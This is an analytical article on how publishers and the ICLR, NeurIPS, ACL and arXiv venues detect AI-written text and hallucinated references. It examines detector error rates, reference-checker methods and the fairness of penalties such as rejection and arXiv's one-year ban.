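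He and Bu's method estimates the share of LLM text in a group of papers without labelling any of them. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences and 11% of LLM-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a journal's sentences, LLMs wrote about a fifth of all the journal's sentences, because 80% × 1% + 20% × 11% = 3%. But people wrote more than a quarter of the sentences that contain the word, so finding it in one author's paper proves little. The real calculation combines many words, but He and Bu still warn about applying it to single manuscripts.

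He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 (0.1%) that disclosed LLM help with writing. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, when they estimate that one paper disclosed LLM use for every 40 that showed signs of it. The count is probably too low, because they looked in methods sections and acknowledgments, but some journals want the statement just before the references, and a few take it in the cover letter or submission system, where readers never see it.

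The study's title claims more than the evidence supports. Almost all the journals with disclosure rules let authors use AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect those rules to reduce its use. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied. The disclosure figures are a fairer test, but they are also discouraging. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed LLM use were in journals with a policy, which is close to those journals' share of the total. A later version of the study, with more than a million full texts, again found similar levels of suspected LLM text in journals with and without policies, according to The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*.

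The Scientist also reports the objection that the findings do not support the use of detection software, and the objection seems right. He and Bu show that asking authors to disclose AI use is not enough, but they did not test whether screening makes authors more honest. A publisher could test this by telling authors at some of its journals that it checks declarations against a detector, then comparing disclosure rates with those at its other journals.

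### Advice on acting on a score

COPE's July 2025 forum on AI discussed cases in which an editor suspects authors of undisclosed AI use. Zhou and Soulière later wrote that no uniform, formal guidance existed and suggested handling these cases like a suspected conflict of interest that nobody can prove. The editor would write to the authors in neutral terms, say that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, and ask whether they used any. If they did, they would correct the disclosure statement and the review would continue. If their answers didn't satisfy the editor, the journal could reject the paper, and it could contact their institution if it found evidence of research misconduct.

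The last step is hard to reconcile with their advice against rejecting a manuscript on suspicion alone, since an honest author may have only a denial to offer. COPE now accepts undisclosed AI involvement as a ground for retraction too, but an editor needs better evidence than a score and an unconvincing email to retract a paper on that ground.

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, it tells editors to ask authors about AI use and does not mention detectors. It forbids editors and reviewers to upload a manuscript, without the authors' permission, to any AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality. Many free detectors would fall under that rule. In *Ethics Clinic*, Talbot (2025) describes such a case, which a COPE council member presented at an editors' meeting. A reviewer had put a manuscript through an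 open AI checker without asking the journal, and reported a result of 75–82%. The journal then had to deal with both the reviewer's breach of confidentiality and an unproven suspicion about the author.

STM leaves more decisions to each publisher. Its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) sorts the ways authors use AI into categories, and publishers choose which categories authors must declare. STM's Integrity Hub includes an AI-text detector from Springer Nature, but editors make the final decision (STM's *AI in Science*). Hylke Koers, of the STM subsidiary that runs the hub, told Chemistry World that the hub is meant to provide signals to publishing teams, who decide whether to reject a paper, investigate it or send it for review.

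Wu Di, an editor at the Chinese journal *Keji Tongbao*, told China Youth Daily (*AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”*, 2026) that his office uses AI-detector results only for reference. If something looks doubtful, the office asks the authors for raw data, images, analysis code and a statement of how they used AI. These requests are more useful than arguing over wording because they test whether the research took place.

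Asking for data takes time that editors increasingly lack. China Youth Daily reports that IOP Publishing's submissions rose by 55% in three years, while the share good enough to send to reviewers fell from 63.5% to 44.5%. The number of papers its staff turn away before review has therefore more than doubled.

### When the tools disagree

Zhou and Soulière advise editors to look for other clues when a detector flags a manuscript, such as fake references or suspicious email addresses. Publishers often get these clues from other software. In July 2025 Frontiers, an open-access publisher, added paper-mill detection tools from two outside companies to its own screening system (*Frontiers broadens AI‑driven integrity checks* (2025)). But when Frontiers compared three paper-mill tools in 2026, the tools flagged manuscripts at different rates and seldom flagged the same ones.

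Suppose one tool flags 100 of 10,000 manuscripts, another flags 300, and their flags overlap on 10. That leaves 90 manuscripts that only the first tool flagged and 290 that only the second flagged. Each of these 380 is either a false alarm by the tool that flagged it or a fake that the other tool missed, so the tools make at least 380 mistakes between them. Comparing their flags can't show which tool made each mistake.

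An editor who investigates every flag has 390 manuscripts to read. Investigating only those flagged by both tools reduces that to 10, but the other 380 then move forward as if nobody had raised a concern. Neither policy is obviously right. Paper mills work in different ways, so a tool that looks for stock wording may catch fakes that a tool based on authors' publishing histories misses, and an editor who requires agreement would miss them too. Agreement is also weaker evidence if both developers trained their tools on the same retracted papers, since the tools may then make the same mistakes.

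Adding tools may not catch more fakes either. In September 2025 the Integrity Hub had 15 tools and intercepted about 1,000 suspected paper-mill submissions a month, according to STM (2025). It now has 20 tools, and in June 2026 it again intercepted about 1,000. This is weak evidence, because both totals are rounded and the number of papers screened may have changed.

When the tools disagree, the same manuscript can pass at one journal and arouse suspicion at the next because the two publishers bought different software. A publisher could find out how far to trust each tool by having staff investigate a random sample of the manuscripts that only one tool flagged. It would need a second sample, from the manuscripts that no tool flagged, to estimate how many fakes they all miss.

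## ICLR 2026: automated flags checked by people

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a major annual machine learning conference. For its 2026 meeting, the organisers ran software over every submission and review. They treated the software's flags as leads for people to follow up, and rejected a paper for a false reference only after several people had looked at it.

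According to ICLR's March retrospective (ICLR, 2026), the conference received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that the reviewers were unpaid and had two weeks to assess five papers.

ICLR had announced its rules on LLMs in advance. Authors and reviewers could use LLMs if they disclosed it, and they were responsible for whatever the LLM produced. ICLR warned that it could desk-reject the submissions of anyone who broke these rules.

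### What outsiders found

ICLR makes submissions and reviews public during review, so anyone can analyse them. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that an LLM had written some of the reviews he received, and offered a reward for an analysis of the whole conference. The detector company Pangram did the analysis. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half (Pangram, 2025).

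False positives on reviews written without AI can't explain a number that large. Pangram also ran the detector on the conference's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it classified none of them as fully AI-generated. There were more than 10,000 of those reviews, according to Plagiarism Today, so the detector's false positive rate is probably below 0.03%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 20 of 60,000 human-written reviews.

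Polished reviews are a bigger problem, because ICLR let reviewers use an LLM to correct their English. In an earlier test, detectors classified about 3% of such reviews as fully AI-generated. At that rate, only about 2,300 ICLR reviews would get this label even if people had written every review and had an LLM polish it. Heavier rewriting could raise that number, but many reviewers probably let an LLM write the whole review.

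The fully AI-generated reviews also had higher scores, averaging 4.4 against 4.1 for fully human ones. Pangram concludes that reviewers had let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but the scores don't prove it, since reviewers who use a chatbot may already be more lenient or know less about the subject.

In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues describe how GPTZero, another detector company, scanned 300 submissions with its reference checker and flagged 90. People then examined the flags and confirmed at least one false reference in each of 50 submissions. Three to five reviewers had already read each of these papers, and most had missed the problem. Some of the papers had average scores of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been accepted.

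Not all of the 50 papers cited works that don't exist. In about a dozen of the published examples, the title belongs to a real paper but most or all of the listed authors are wrong. This error is common. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026), in *CITEANCHOR*, traced 423 false references from real manuscripts and found that 252 of them each pointed to one identifiable work. In 185 of those, only the authors were wrong. A reader can still find such a paper by its title, so the error damages the research record less than an invented work does. But it denies the real authors credit and suggests that nobody compared the reference with the paper.

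### How a reference checker works

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HALLUCITECHECKER*, describe a simple reference checker that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe a more elaborate one, CiteTracer, which uses LLMs and searches the web. Most checkers follow some version of these steps:

1. Find the reference list in the PDF, separate the entries and rejoin any that run across a page or column break.
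2. Label the parts of each entry, such as the authors, title, year and journal.
3. Look up the title, or an identifier such as a DOI, in bibliographic databases.
4. Score how closely the cited title matches the nearest record.
5. If no database has a good match, search the web.
6. List the references that remain unconfirmed, preferably with the closest record found.

HalluCiteChecker skips the web search and relies on the title. It counts the edits needed to turn the cited title into the one in the database, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character:

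similarity = 1 − (edits / length of the longer title)

The program accepts a similarity of 0.9 or more. The title "Attention is all you need" has 25 characters, including spaces. If an author types "Atention", one edit corrects it and the similarity is 0.96, so the reference passes. If an LLM writes "Attention is all we need", turning "we" into "you" takes three edits, so the similarity is 0.88 and the program flags the reference.

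A longer title can contain more errors and still pass. One well-known paper on neural networks has a 151-character title, so a citation can differ from it by 15 edits and be accepted. If an LLM changed "nonlinear" to "linear" in that title, the meaning would change but the similarity would still be 0.98. A program that compares only titles will also accept a real title with invented authors, which is the fault in many of GPTZero's examples.

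CiteTracer compares all the fields in a reference. It first checks a store of references it has already verified and any link in the reference itself, because these take the least work. It then queries eight scholarly sources and, if necessary, searches the web, stopping as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. It treats contradictory information differently from missing information. For example, it reports an error if a database gives different page numbers from the citation, but if no source gives any page numbers, it classes the reference as "potential" and leaves it for a person to check.

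### Why real references fail

ICLR's own software flagged a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English, while the database held the original title. Databases also omit many books, archival documents and web pages. HalluCiteChecker searches only three collections, which mainly cover computing, physics, mathematics and language technology, so it may flag a philosophy book that a computer scientist has good reason to cite. Sakai and colleagues accept this limited coverage partly to protect confidentiality, since a program that works offline never sends unpublished manuscripts to an outside service.

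Other false flags come from errors in extracting references from the PDF. If a parser cuts a title in half, the database search will fail however good the database is. Li and colleagues found that a rule-based parser extracted the authors correctly from only 85.6% of references. Having an LLM reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

Sometimes the records disagree. A preprint and its published version may have different years and venues, and an author may appear as "Kate" in one record and "Katherine" in another. Tong and colleagues point out that incomplete records can also hide errors. If a record has no page numbers, checking a citation against it won't reveal that the citation's page numbers are invented.

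### Testing the checkers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (July 2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 correct and 33 problematic.

| Tool | Problematic references flagged (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
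| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the real references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the real ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. The test may have understated HalRef's accuracy, because the tool is designed for PDFs laid out in the style of one group of conferences.

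The sample was small and difficult. One document supplied 65 of the references and 26 of the problematic ones, so an awkward layout in that document could account for many of the errors. The problematic references also included real works with a wrong DOI or venue, which are harder to spot than invented ones. But nearly a third of the references were problematic, far more than in an ordinary paper, which made the tools' flags more likely to be right than they would be in normal use. If only one reference in 100 were problematic and RefChecker's error rates stayed the same, about one in 50 of its flags would be right.

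Developers report much better results for their own tools. CiteAudit's developers first reported an accuracy of 97.2% for their LLM-based checker, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. On references from real manuscripts, they said it caught all 467 false ones and flagged 100 of 2,889 real ones. In the current version of their paper, *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 94.9%, with 23 false references missed and 149 real ones flagged.

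The 97.2% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the references in that test were real, so a program that accepted every reference would be 86% accurate. Performance also depends on the LLM inside the checker. When Tong and colleagues reran CiteAudit with a different commercial LLM, it missed 106 of the false references. With a freely downloadable LLM, it missed 245 and flagged 379 real references. A conference that switches to a cheaper LLM therefore needs to test its checker again.

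### Fifty references in one paper

If a reference checker wrongly flags a share *f* of real references, and its errors are independent, a paper with *n* real references and no false ones has this chance of at least one flag:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For a paper with 50 references and a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 39.5%. Here is the result for other rates:

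| False positive rate per reference | Clean papers with at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39.5% |
| 5.2% (CiteAudit's current figure) | 93% |

If each ICLR submission had 50 references, the submissions would contain nearly a million references in total. A checker that correctly passed 99% of the real ones would still wrongly flag almost 10,000, so a conference can't reject papers based on these flags alone.

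The errors are unlikely to be independent. An author who cites one book in Portuguese probably cites several, and a layout that causes one parsing error causes them throughout the reference list. When errors cluster, fewer honest papers are flagged, but some get many flags. An area chair who sees eight flags on one paper may take them as strong evidence of fabrication, even though a single cause could have produced all eight.

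The GPTZero scan gives a rough idea of how a commercial checker performs on whole papers. It flagged 40 of the 250 submissions in which people confirmed no false reference, or 16%. With 50 references per paper, that would mean a false positive rate of about 0.35% per reference. In tests by developers of rival tools, GPTZero flagged far more real references, 47% in the test by Shi and colleagues and 37% in the one by Li and colleagues. At either rate, almost every ICLR submission would have had at least one flag, yet 210 of the 300 had none. The tests may have counted minor warnings that GPTZero left out at ICLR, or the company may have used different settings. Either way, a conference shouldn't rely on an error rate measured under different rules.

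### How ICLR checked the references

After the outside findings in November, ICLR said it would use AI-text detectors to help area chairs decide which papers to examine. Because the detectors could be wrong, ICLR would act against a paper only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference.

The conference also ran a reference checker that used several bibliographic databases and a web search. ICLR acknowledges that the checker had "a significant false positive rate". Area chairs examined the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. If they confirmed that a cited work did not exist, or that its details were egregiously wrong, the conference desk-rejected the paper. Authors could appeal.

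This procedure suits this kind of evidence. A person can confirm that a work exists by finding it once, so most false alarms are quick to dismiss. Showing that a work doesn't exist is harder, and the authors are best placed to correct a mistake because they can send a copy. But at ICLR they apparently could do this only after rejection. Asking them first would have taken longer, but it would have prevented unjust rejections over real but obscure sources.

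ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions for violations of all kinds, and its retrospective does not break down the total. Li and colleagues counted 647 papers in the public list of desk rejections that were rejected for fabricated references, or 3.3% of submissions. GPTZero had found false references in 17% of its 300 papers, which would correspond to more than 3,000 submissions, but the company did not describe those papers as a random sample. Authors also withdrew 5,042 submissions, some of which may have contained false references. The number of submissions with false references was therefore probably higher than 647, but how much higher is unknown.

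The retrospective does not report how many papers people cleared or how many appeals succeeded, so nobody outside the conference can calculate how often the process went wrong. Li and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran CiteTracer on 807 references from the 647 rejected papers, and it classed 796 as hallucinated, 11 as uncertain and none as real. In their tests, CiteTracer recognised about nine in ten real references, so if the chairs had rejected papers over ordinary, well-indexed works, it would probably have recognised most of those works. It is less useful for checking decisions about translated titles or obscure books, because it searches the same kinds of sources as ICLR's software and could make the same mistakes.

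### How ICLR handled the reviews

ICLR could not handle reviews the same way, because no search can confirm that an LLM wrote one. It ran two AI-text detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs then treated this result as one sign of a review's quality, much as they would if the review were suspiciously short. ICLR says it will remove reviewers from its pool if area chairs repeatedly flag their reviews as poor.

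Requiring two detectors to flag a review reduces false positives. If each wrongly flagged 1% of 60,000 human-written reviews and their errors were unrelated, each would flag 600, but both would flag only about six of the same reviews. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both detectors may wrongly flag a review that a person wrote and an LLM polished.

Having area chairs judge the quality of flagged reviews matters more than adding a second detector. An area chair can read a review and decide whether its criticisms are sound, but can't tell from the text whether the reviewer wrote a draft before opening a chatbot. A careful reviewer with weak English therefore has some protection even when both detectors wrongly flag the review. But an area chair who knows about the flag may read the review less generously. ICLR could have tested this by hiding the flags from some area chairs and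 comparing their ratings with those of area chairs who saw the flags.

The conference also asked authors to report poor reviews privately to area chairs, citing evidence such as false claims in the review. But Plagiarism Today doubts that authors have much reason to report a review that may have raised their score. Authors are more likely to complain about harsh reviews, so an area chair who relied on complaints would miss many poor reviews that were favorable.

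In November, ICLR threatened tougher penalties for very poor reviews, including desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers. The March retrospective mentions removing reviewers from the pool but does not report any papers rejected for this reason. It also does not give the number of reviews that area chairs judged inadequate, so readers cannot tell whether the flags improved the reviewing.

### Who did the work

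The reference checker saved people a lot of searching by reducing nearly a million references to a list they could manage. A reviewer with five papers might have 250 references to look up in two weeks, on top of judging the research, and GPTZero's findings suggest that few reviewers tried.

Area chairs and program chairs then had to check that list. If the conference's flags were right as often as GPTZero's, which people confirmed in 50 of 90 papers, the 647 rejections would imply about 1,200 flagged papers. With at least three people examining each paper, that makes about 3,500 examinations. The chairs' description suggests that ICLR's software was less accurate than GPTZero's, which would make the number higher. The program chairs had the most work per person, because they checked every flagged reference themselves and are far fewer than the area chairs.

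During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review, and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR reset the scores, assigned new area chairs to the submissions and extended the chairs' deadline. ICLR describes that year's workload as unusually large, but the breach probably caused much of it.

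The extra work benefited readers as well as reviewers. Li and colleagues counted at least 807 false references that the process kept out of the conference's published papers. Authors could correct the references and submit the papers elsewhere, which would be good if the research was sound. They could also submit the papers unchanged to a conference that doesn't check references.

For the 2027 conference, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* asks authors for more information by requiring a section on AI use in every paper. Authors must report using an LLM to interpret results or help with proofs, but the policy only recommends reporting its use to find literature or format references. This leniency is odd because an LLM asked to format references can give a real paper the wrong authors.

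### The reference check at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS had a similar rule for its main track in 2026. Under its handbook for authors and reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), authors are responsible for every reference, whatever tools they use, and hallucinated citations violate the Code of Conduct. Tong and colleagues report that the conference ran an automated reference check and people then examined the flags, as at ICLR. Their source is a Reddit discussion, and they do not report how many papers the software flagged or how many the conference rejected.

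Under the handbook, authors accused of plagiarism are entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the chairs make a final decision. The same procedure would suit accusations about references.

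## ACL 2026 and arXiv: penalties for references that do not exist

When several people have searched for a cited work and found nothing, they can be fairly sure it does not exist. They still know little about how the reference got into the paper, and researchers disagree about whether to respond with a correction, a rejection or a ban. In 2026 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its annual conference, and arXiv announced one-year bans for authors.

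### The dispute over NeurIPS 2025

After scanning ICLR submissions, GPTZero ran its reference checker on 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 confirmed false references in about 51 papers (they also give the figure as 53) in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. At least three reviewers had read each paper. Some of the false references should have been easy to spot, with authors called "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname", or arXiv numbers ending in XXXX. One paper had at least 13 of the 100. Other errors were much milder, such as a reference to a real paper that leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else and names the wrong conference.

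The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real work and asked for a formatted reference.

Jessica rejected this defence in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. She thinks conferences should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, even if the rest of the paper is sound, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. Machine-learning researchers know that LLMs make these errors, so she thinks those who leave no time to check don't prioritise getting the facts right. She cared less about whether the 2025 authors could correct their papers than about the tolerance the board had signalled to future authors.

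Her comparison with invented results goes too far for many references. A conclusion drawn from an experiment that never took place has no support, but a familiar fact still stands if one of the six papers cited for it does not exist. An editor can delete the false reference and see which claims, if any, now lack support. Jessica herself tells of a friend who, just before a deadline, gave an LLM a correct reference list and asked it to fix the formatting. The LLM added a nonexistent paper and listed the friend as an author alongside some famous researchers. The friend should have checked the list, but we can infer little about the research from the error.

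The board's explanation is no better as a general defence, because a formatting request is unlikely to produce 13 false references in one paper. Only about 51 papers were involved, so the board could have asked every group of authors what happened.

### Counting affected papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three computational-linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The papers contain about 740,000 references, too many to check by hand, so the researchers used software to narrow the list.

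They extracted the reference lists with character-recognition software because an ordinary parser often lost everything after a page break. They kept only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, which have good catalogues, and compared the titles with those catalogues and two general databases. The program flagged a reference if no title there had a similarity of at least 0.9, calculated with the same formula that HalluCiteChecker uses.

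It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers looked for each work by its link, identifier or page numbers, or searched the web for its title. They called a reference false if they could not find the paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details, such as the authors and the venue, matched no reliable source. They confirmed a false reference in 295 of the flagged papers, or one in ten.

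Only 20 of these papers were from 2024, and 275 were from 2025. The conferences had grown, but the share of affected papers also rose about ninefold, from 0.28% to 2.6%. The share with at least one flag rose only from 14% to 18%, so counting flags without checking them would have understated the increase.

| Flags on the paper | Papers flagged | Papers confirmed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
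| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 | 86% |

At these conferences, a paper with many flags usually had something wrong with its references, although a single layout fault can also produce many flags. Two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, which suggests that most had few false references. That is uncertain because the researchers stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one false reference, and they didn't check references to most other journals and conferences.

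Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties, partly because an author can pick up a false reference without using an LLM. Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 ACL paper on attacking LLMs, and at least two papers have cited it. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who copied that entry had evidently not opened the paper. They recommend that authors run a checker before submitting, and that conferences ask for corrections when only a few references are false. The ACL Anthology, the online archive of these conferences, already accepts corrections to published papers.

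### Rejected after acceptance

ACL was much stricter. According to its statement on the rejections, reviewers had already found many non-existent references during review, and those submissions had been rejected. The program chairs also ran software over the final versions of accepted papers. Program chairs and senior area chairs examined every flagged citation and found that over 100 papers cited works that did not exist. They rejected all of these papers "with sincere regret", knowing that some authors might already have made travel plans. They wrote that it made no difference whether a person or an LLM had produced the false reference.

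In an update at the top of the statement, ACL later reported a decision made in a meeting with its executive: "affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process". The update does not withdraw the rejections or return any paper to the 2026 conference. The statement does not mention an appeal or a chance for authors to reply before the decision.

Senior chairs checked the flags, so the evidence was probably about as good as ICLR's. The penalty is harder to defend because reviewers had already judged the research worth publishing, and most authors could have corrected or deleted a false reference within a day. Rejecting the papers kept the false references out of ACL's proceedings, but it also delayed research that was probably sound and that a second set of reviewers will have to read.

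The best argument for ACL's decision is deterrence. If a conference lets authors fix whatever its software finds, they have little reason to check references themselves. But applying the same penalty at submission would deter authors just as well and waste less reviewing. The chairs say they could use an automated system on the final papers because these no longer had to be anonymous. An offline checker such as HalluCiteChecker would have let them check anonymous submissions too.

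### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced on X that arXiv would ban authors for one year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. Dietterich (2026) wrote that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". His examples were hallucinated references and comments left behind by the LLM, such as an offer to revise a summary or a note telling the authors to replace the data in a table with real numbers. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

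arXiv still lets authors use LLMs if they disclose it. It had penalised authors for breaking its code of conduct before, but Nature reported that until recently it had no standard penalty for misusing generative AI. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicising the penalties as a deterrent.

He also told 404 Media, in remarks that Slashdot (2026) reprinted, that a single offence is enough, and outlined how arXiv decides. Together with what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026), the process is:

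1. An algorithm picks out suspect papers, or a reader complains about one that is already online.
2. A moderator documents the problem.
3. The section chair confirms it before arXiv imposes the penalty.
4. The authors can appeal.
5. After the year is over, a banned author can ask for reinstatement.

Having a second person confirm the evidence protects researchers, but the appeal may protect them less. According to arXiv's page *Appealing a moderation decision*, authors who appeal an ordinary moderation decision, such as a refusal to post a paper, get no detailed feedback, and a denial is final. It is unclear whether appeals against bans work the same way. If they do, a researcher could lose access for a year without learning why arXiv rejected their explanation.

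The requirement after the ban caused the most alarm. Preprints normally appear before peer review, so the blog Economist Writing Every Day called the requirement essentially a lifetime ban on using arXiv for preprints. Sigurðsson replied that the added consequences were largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. By July he was describing a milder rule to CERN Courier, under which arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the ban, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. This rule is much easier to defend than a permanent requirement, but authors who saw only the May announcement would not know about it.

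arXiv has used the penalty. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news outlet, carried a summary of a later Nature report, which said that arXiv had banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references. It did not give a number.

### Speeding ticket or grounds for retraction

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared citing a hallucinated reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit. He told Grove (2026), in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, that it deserved "a speeding ticket", not "the death penalty". He thinks it is much worse to cite a real paper for something it does not show, because invented references are too obviously wrong to damage the literature. That is true for readers who look up the reference, but some authors evidently don't, since the non-existent paper in Google Scholar has been cited more than once.

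David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, would retract papers even for unintentional hallucinations. He asked how anyone could trust authors to scrutinise their data if they can't be bothered to check their references. Dietterich made the same argument to Nature. The argument is plausible, and researchers could test it by rerunning the code from papers with and without false references and comparing how often the results hold up. Without such a test, a false reference is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper, but weak evidence that the rest is wrong.

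A nonexistent reference is better evidence of carelessness. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent works, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Authors can therefore avoid most of the risk by using these tools to find literature, but they still have to reread the list if they then ask a chatbot to format it.

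Some reference errors show more carelessness than others. If readers can still identify the cited paper despite a wrong author or year, a correction is enough. If a paper cites several works that nobody can find, an editor has reason to reject it and ask how the authors wrote it. The British Educational Research Association lets its journal editors reject an article or ask for corrections, depending on how severe the errors are. It also removed 19 papers in May 2026 after Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, pointed out suspected hallucinated references in education journals. He told Grove that a one-year ban was "lenient, if anything".

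arXiv's rule treats very different kinds of evidence alike. An LLM's leftover offer to revise a summary shows that nobody proofread that page. A note that the numbers in a table are only illustrative suggests that the results themselves are invented, which is far more serious. Luca Ambrogioni, an AI researcher at the Donders Institute, complained in Wilkins (2026), in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations*, that a copying error can slip into the supplement of an otherwise good paper. A warning for a first slip of that kind, and a ban for invented data, would fit the offences better.

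### Holding every co-author responsible

arXiv's code of conduct makes each author who signs a paper fully responsible for everything in it. Miller objected that an author may be unable to verify a reference in a language that only a co-author reads. But someone who can't read a Portuguese book can still find out whether it exists, and four authors who split 40 references would have only ten each to look up.

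A stronger objection is that one person's lapse can get every author banned for a year. arXiv has a practical reason for holding authors jointly responsible, since it can't easily find out who pasted what, and authors could otherwise blame one another. Yet it makes an exception for very large teams. If a member of a physics collaboration with thousands of authors posts an offending paper without clearance, arXiv will leave the collaboration to identify and punish that person. arXiv could offer smaller teams something similar by letting authors use drafts or emails on appeal to show who added the reference.

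Some papers list people, or whole collaborations, who never agreed to be authors. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich whether he would be banned if a stranger put his name on an AI-generated paper. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only to people who consented. He said that adding someone without their knowledge is serious misconduct, which arXiv would generally refer to the relevant institutions. Another researcher who replied to Dietterich suggested asking every co-author to confirm authorship. If arXiv did this before posting a paper, it would know who had consented and would give each author a last chance to read the references.

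### Junior researchers and uneven scrutiny

The same ban hurts some authors more than others. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, says in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in computer science and AI, having a complete paper on arXiv can itself bring status. A doctoral student applying for jobs may not be able to wait a year to post the next paper, as a professor with a permanent job can, and is also less able to insist that a supervisor recheck the references.

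Critics also expect arXiv to enforce the rule unevenly. One reader of the physics blog 4gravitons (2026) predicted that a well-known professor would get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less connected institution would get the ban. The blogger, a physicist who supports the rule, agreed that enforcement would not be uniform but thought that writing style alone could not trigger a ban. That seems right, since a moderator has to find something like a false reference before a ban is imposed, but style can still affect which papers a moderator examines. Dietterich wrote that arXiv uses "a standard LLM detection algorithm" to choose papers for scrutiny and agreed that this process could be biased.

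Suppose two groups of authors each submit 1,000 papers, and 20 papers in each group contain false references. If the algorithm flags 60% of those papers in the first group and 20% in the second, moderators will find 12 in the first and four in the second. Every ban would be correct, but authors in the first group would be three times as likely to be banned for the same offence. Pratama's test suggests that such a difference is possible, because GPTZero labelled LLM-edited abstracts as fully AI more than twice as often when the authors worked outside English-speaking countries. arXiv's algorithm may behave differently, and Dietterich invited researchers to study it. Moderators could measure any bias by checking the references in a random sample of the papers the algorithm doesn't flag.

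### Whether arXiv can enforce the ban

Richardson doubted that arXiv could handle every case. He cited an estimate that it would receive thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references every year, and staff would have to judge each one and answer appeals. If arXiv pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to change their habits.

The conference figures allow a rough estimate of how many papers arXiv's moderators would have to check. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. If Sakai and colleagues' program flagged the same share of these as it did of the 2025 conference papers, moderators would have about 7,300 papers to check in a month, and about 1,000 of them would contain a false reference. The true numbers could be different, because arXiv covers many other fields and its submissions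 have not passed peer review. arXiv has only about 300 moderators, all volunteers, who already handle about 1,000 papers a day.

arXiv could reduce the work by investigating only papers with several flags. If Sakai and colleagues had done this with a minimum of four flags, they would have checked 77 papers instead of 2,950 and confirmed 59 of them. They would have missed 236 affected papers, most of which had only one or two flags. For a penalty as severe as a ban, that is a reasonable trade. arXiv could send the other authors an automatic request to check the flagged references, without accusing anyone.

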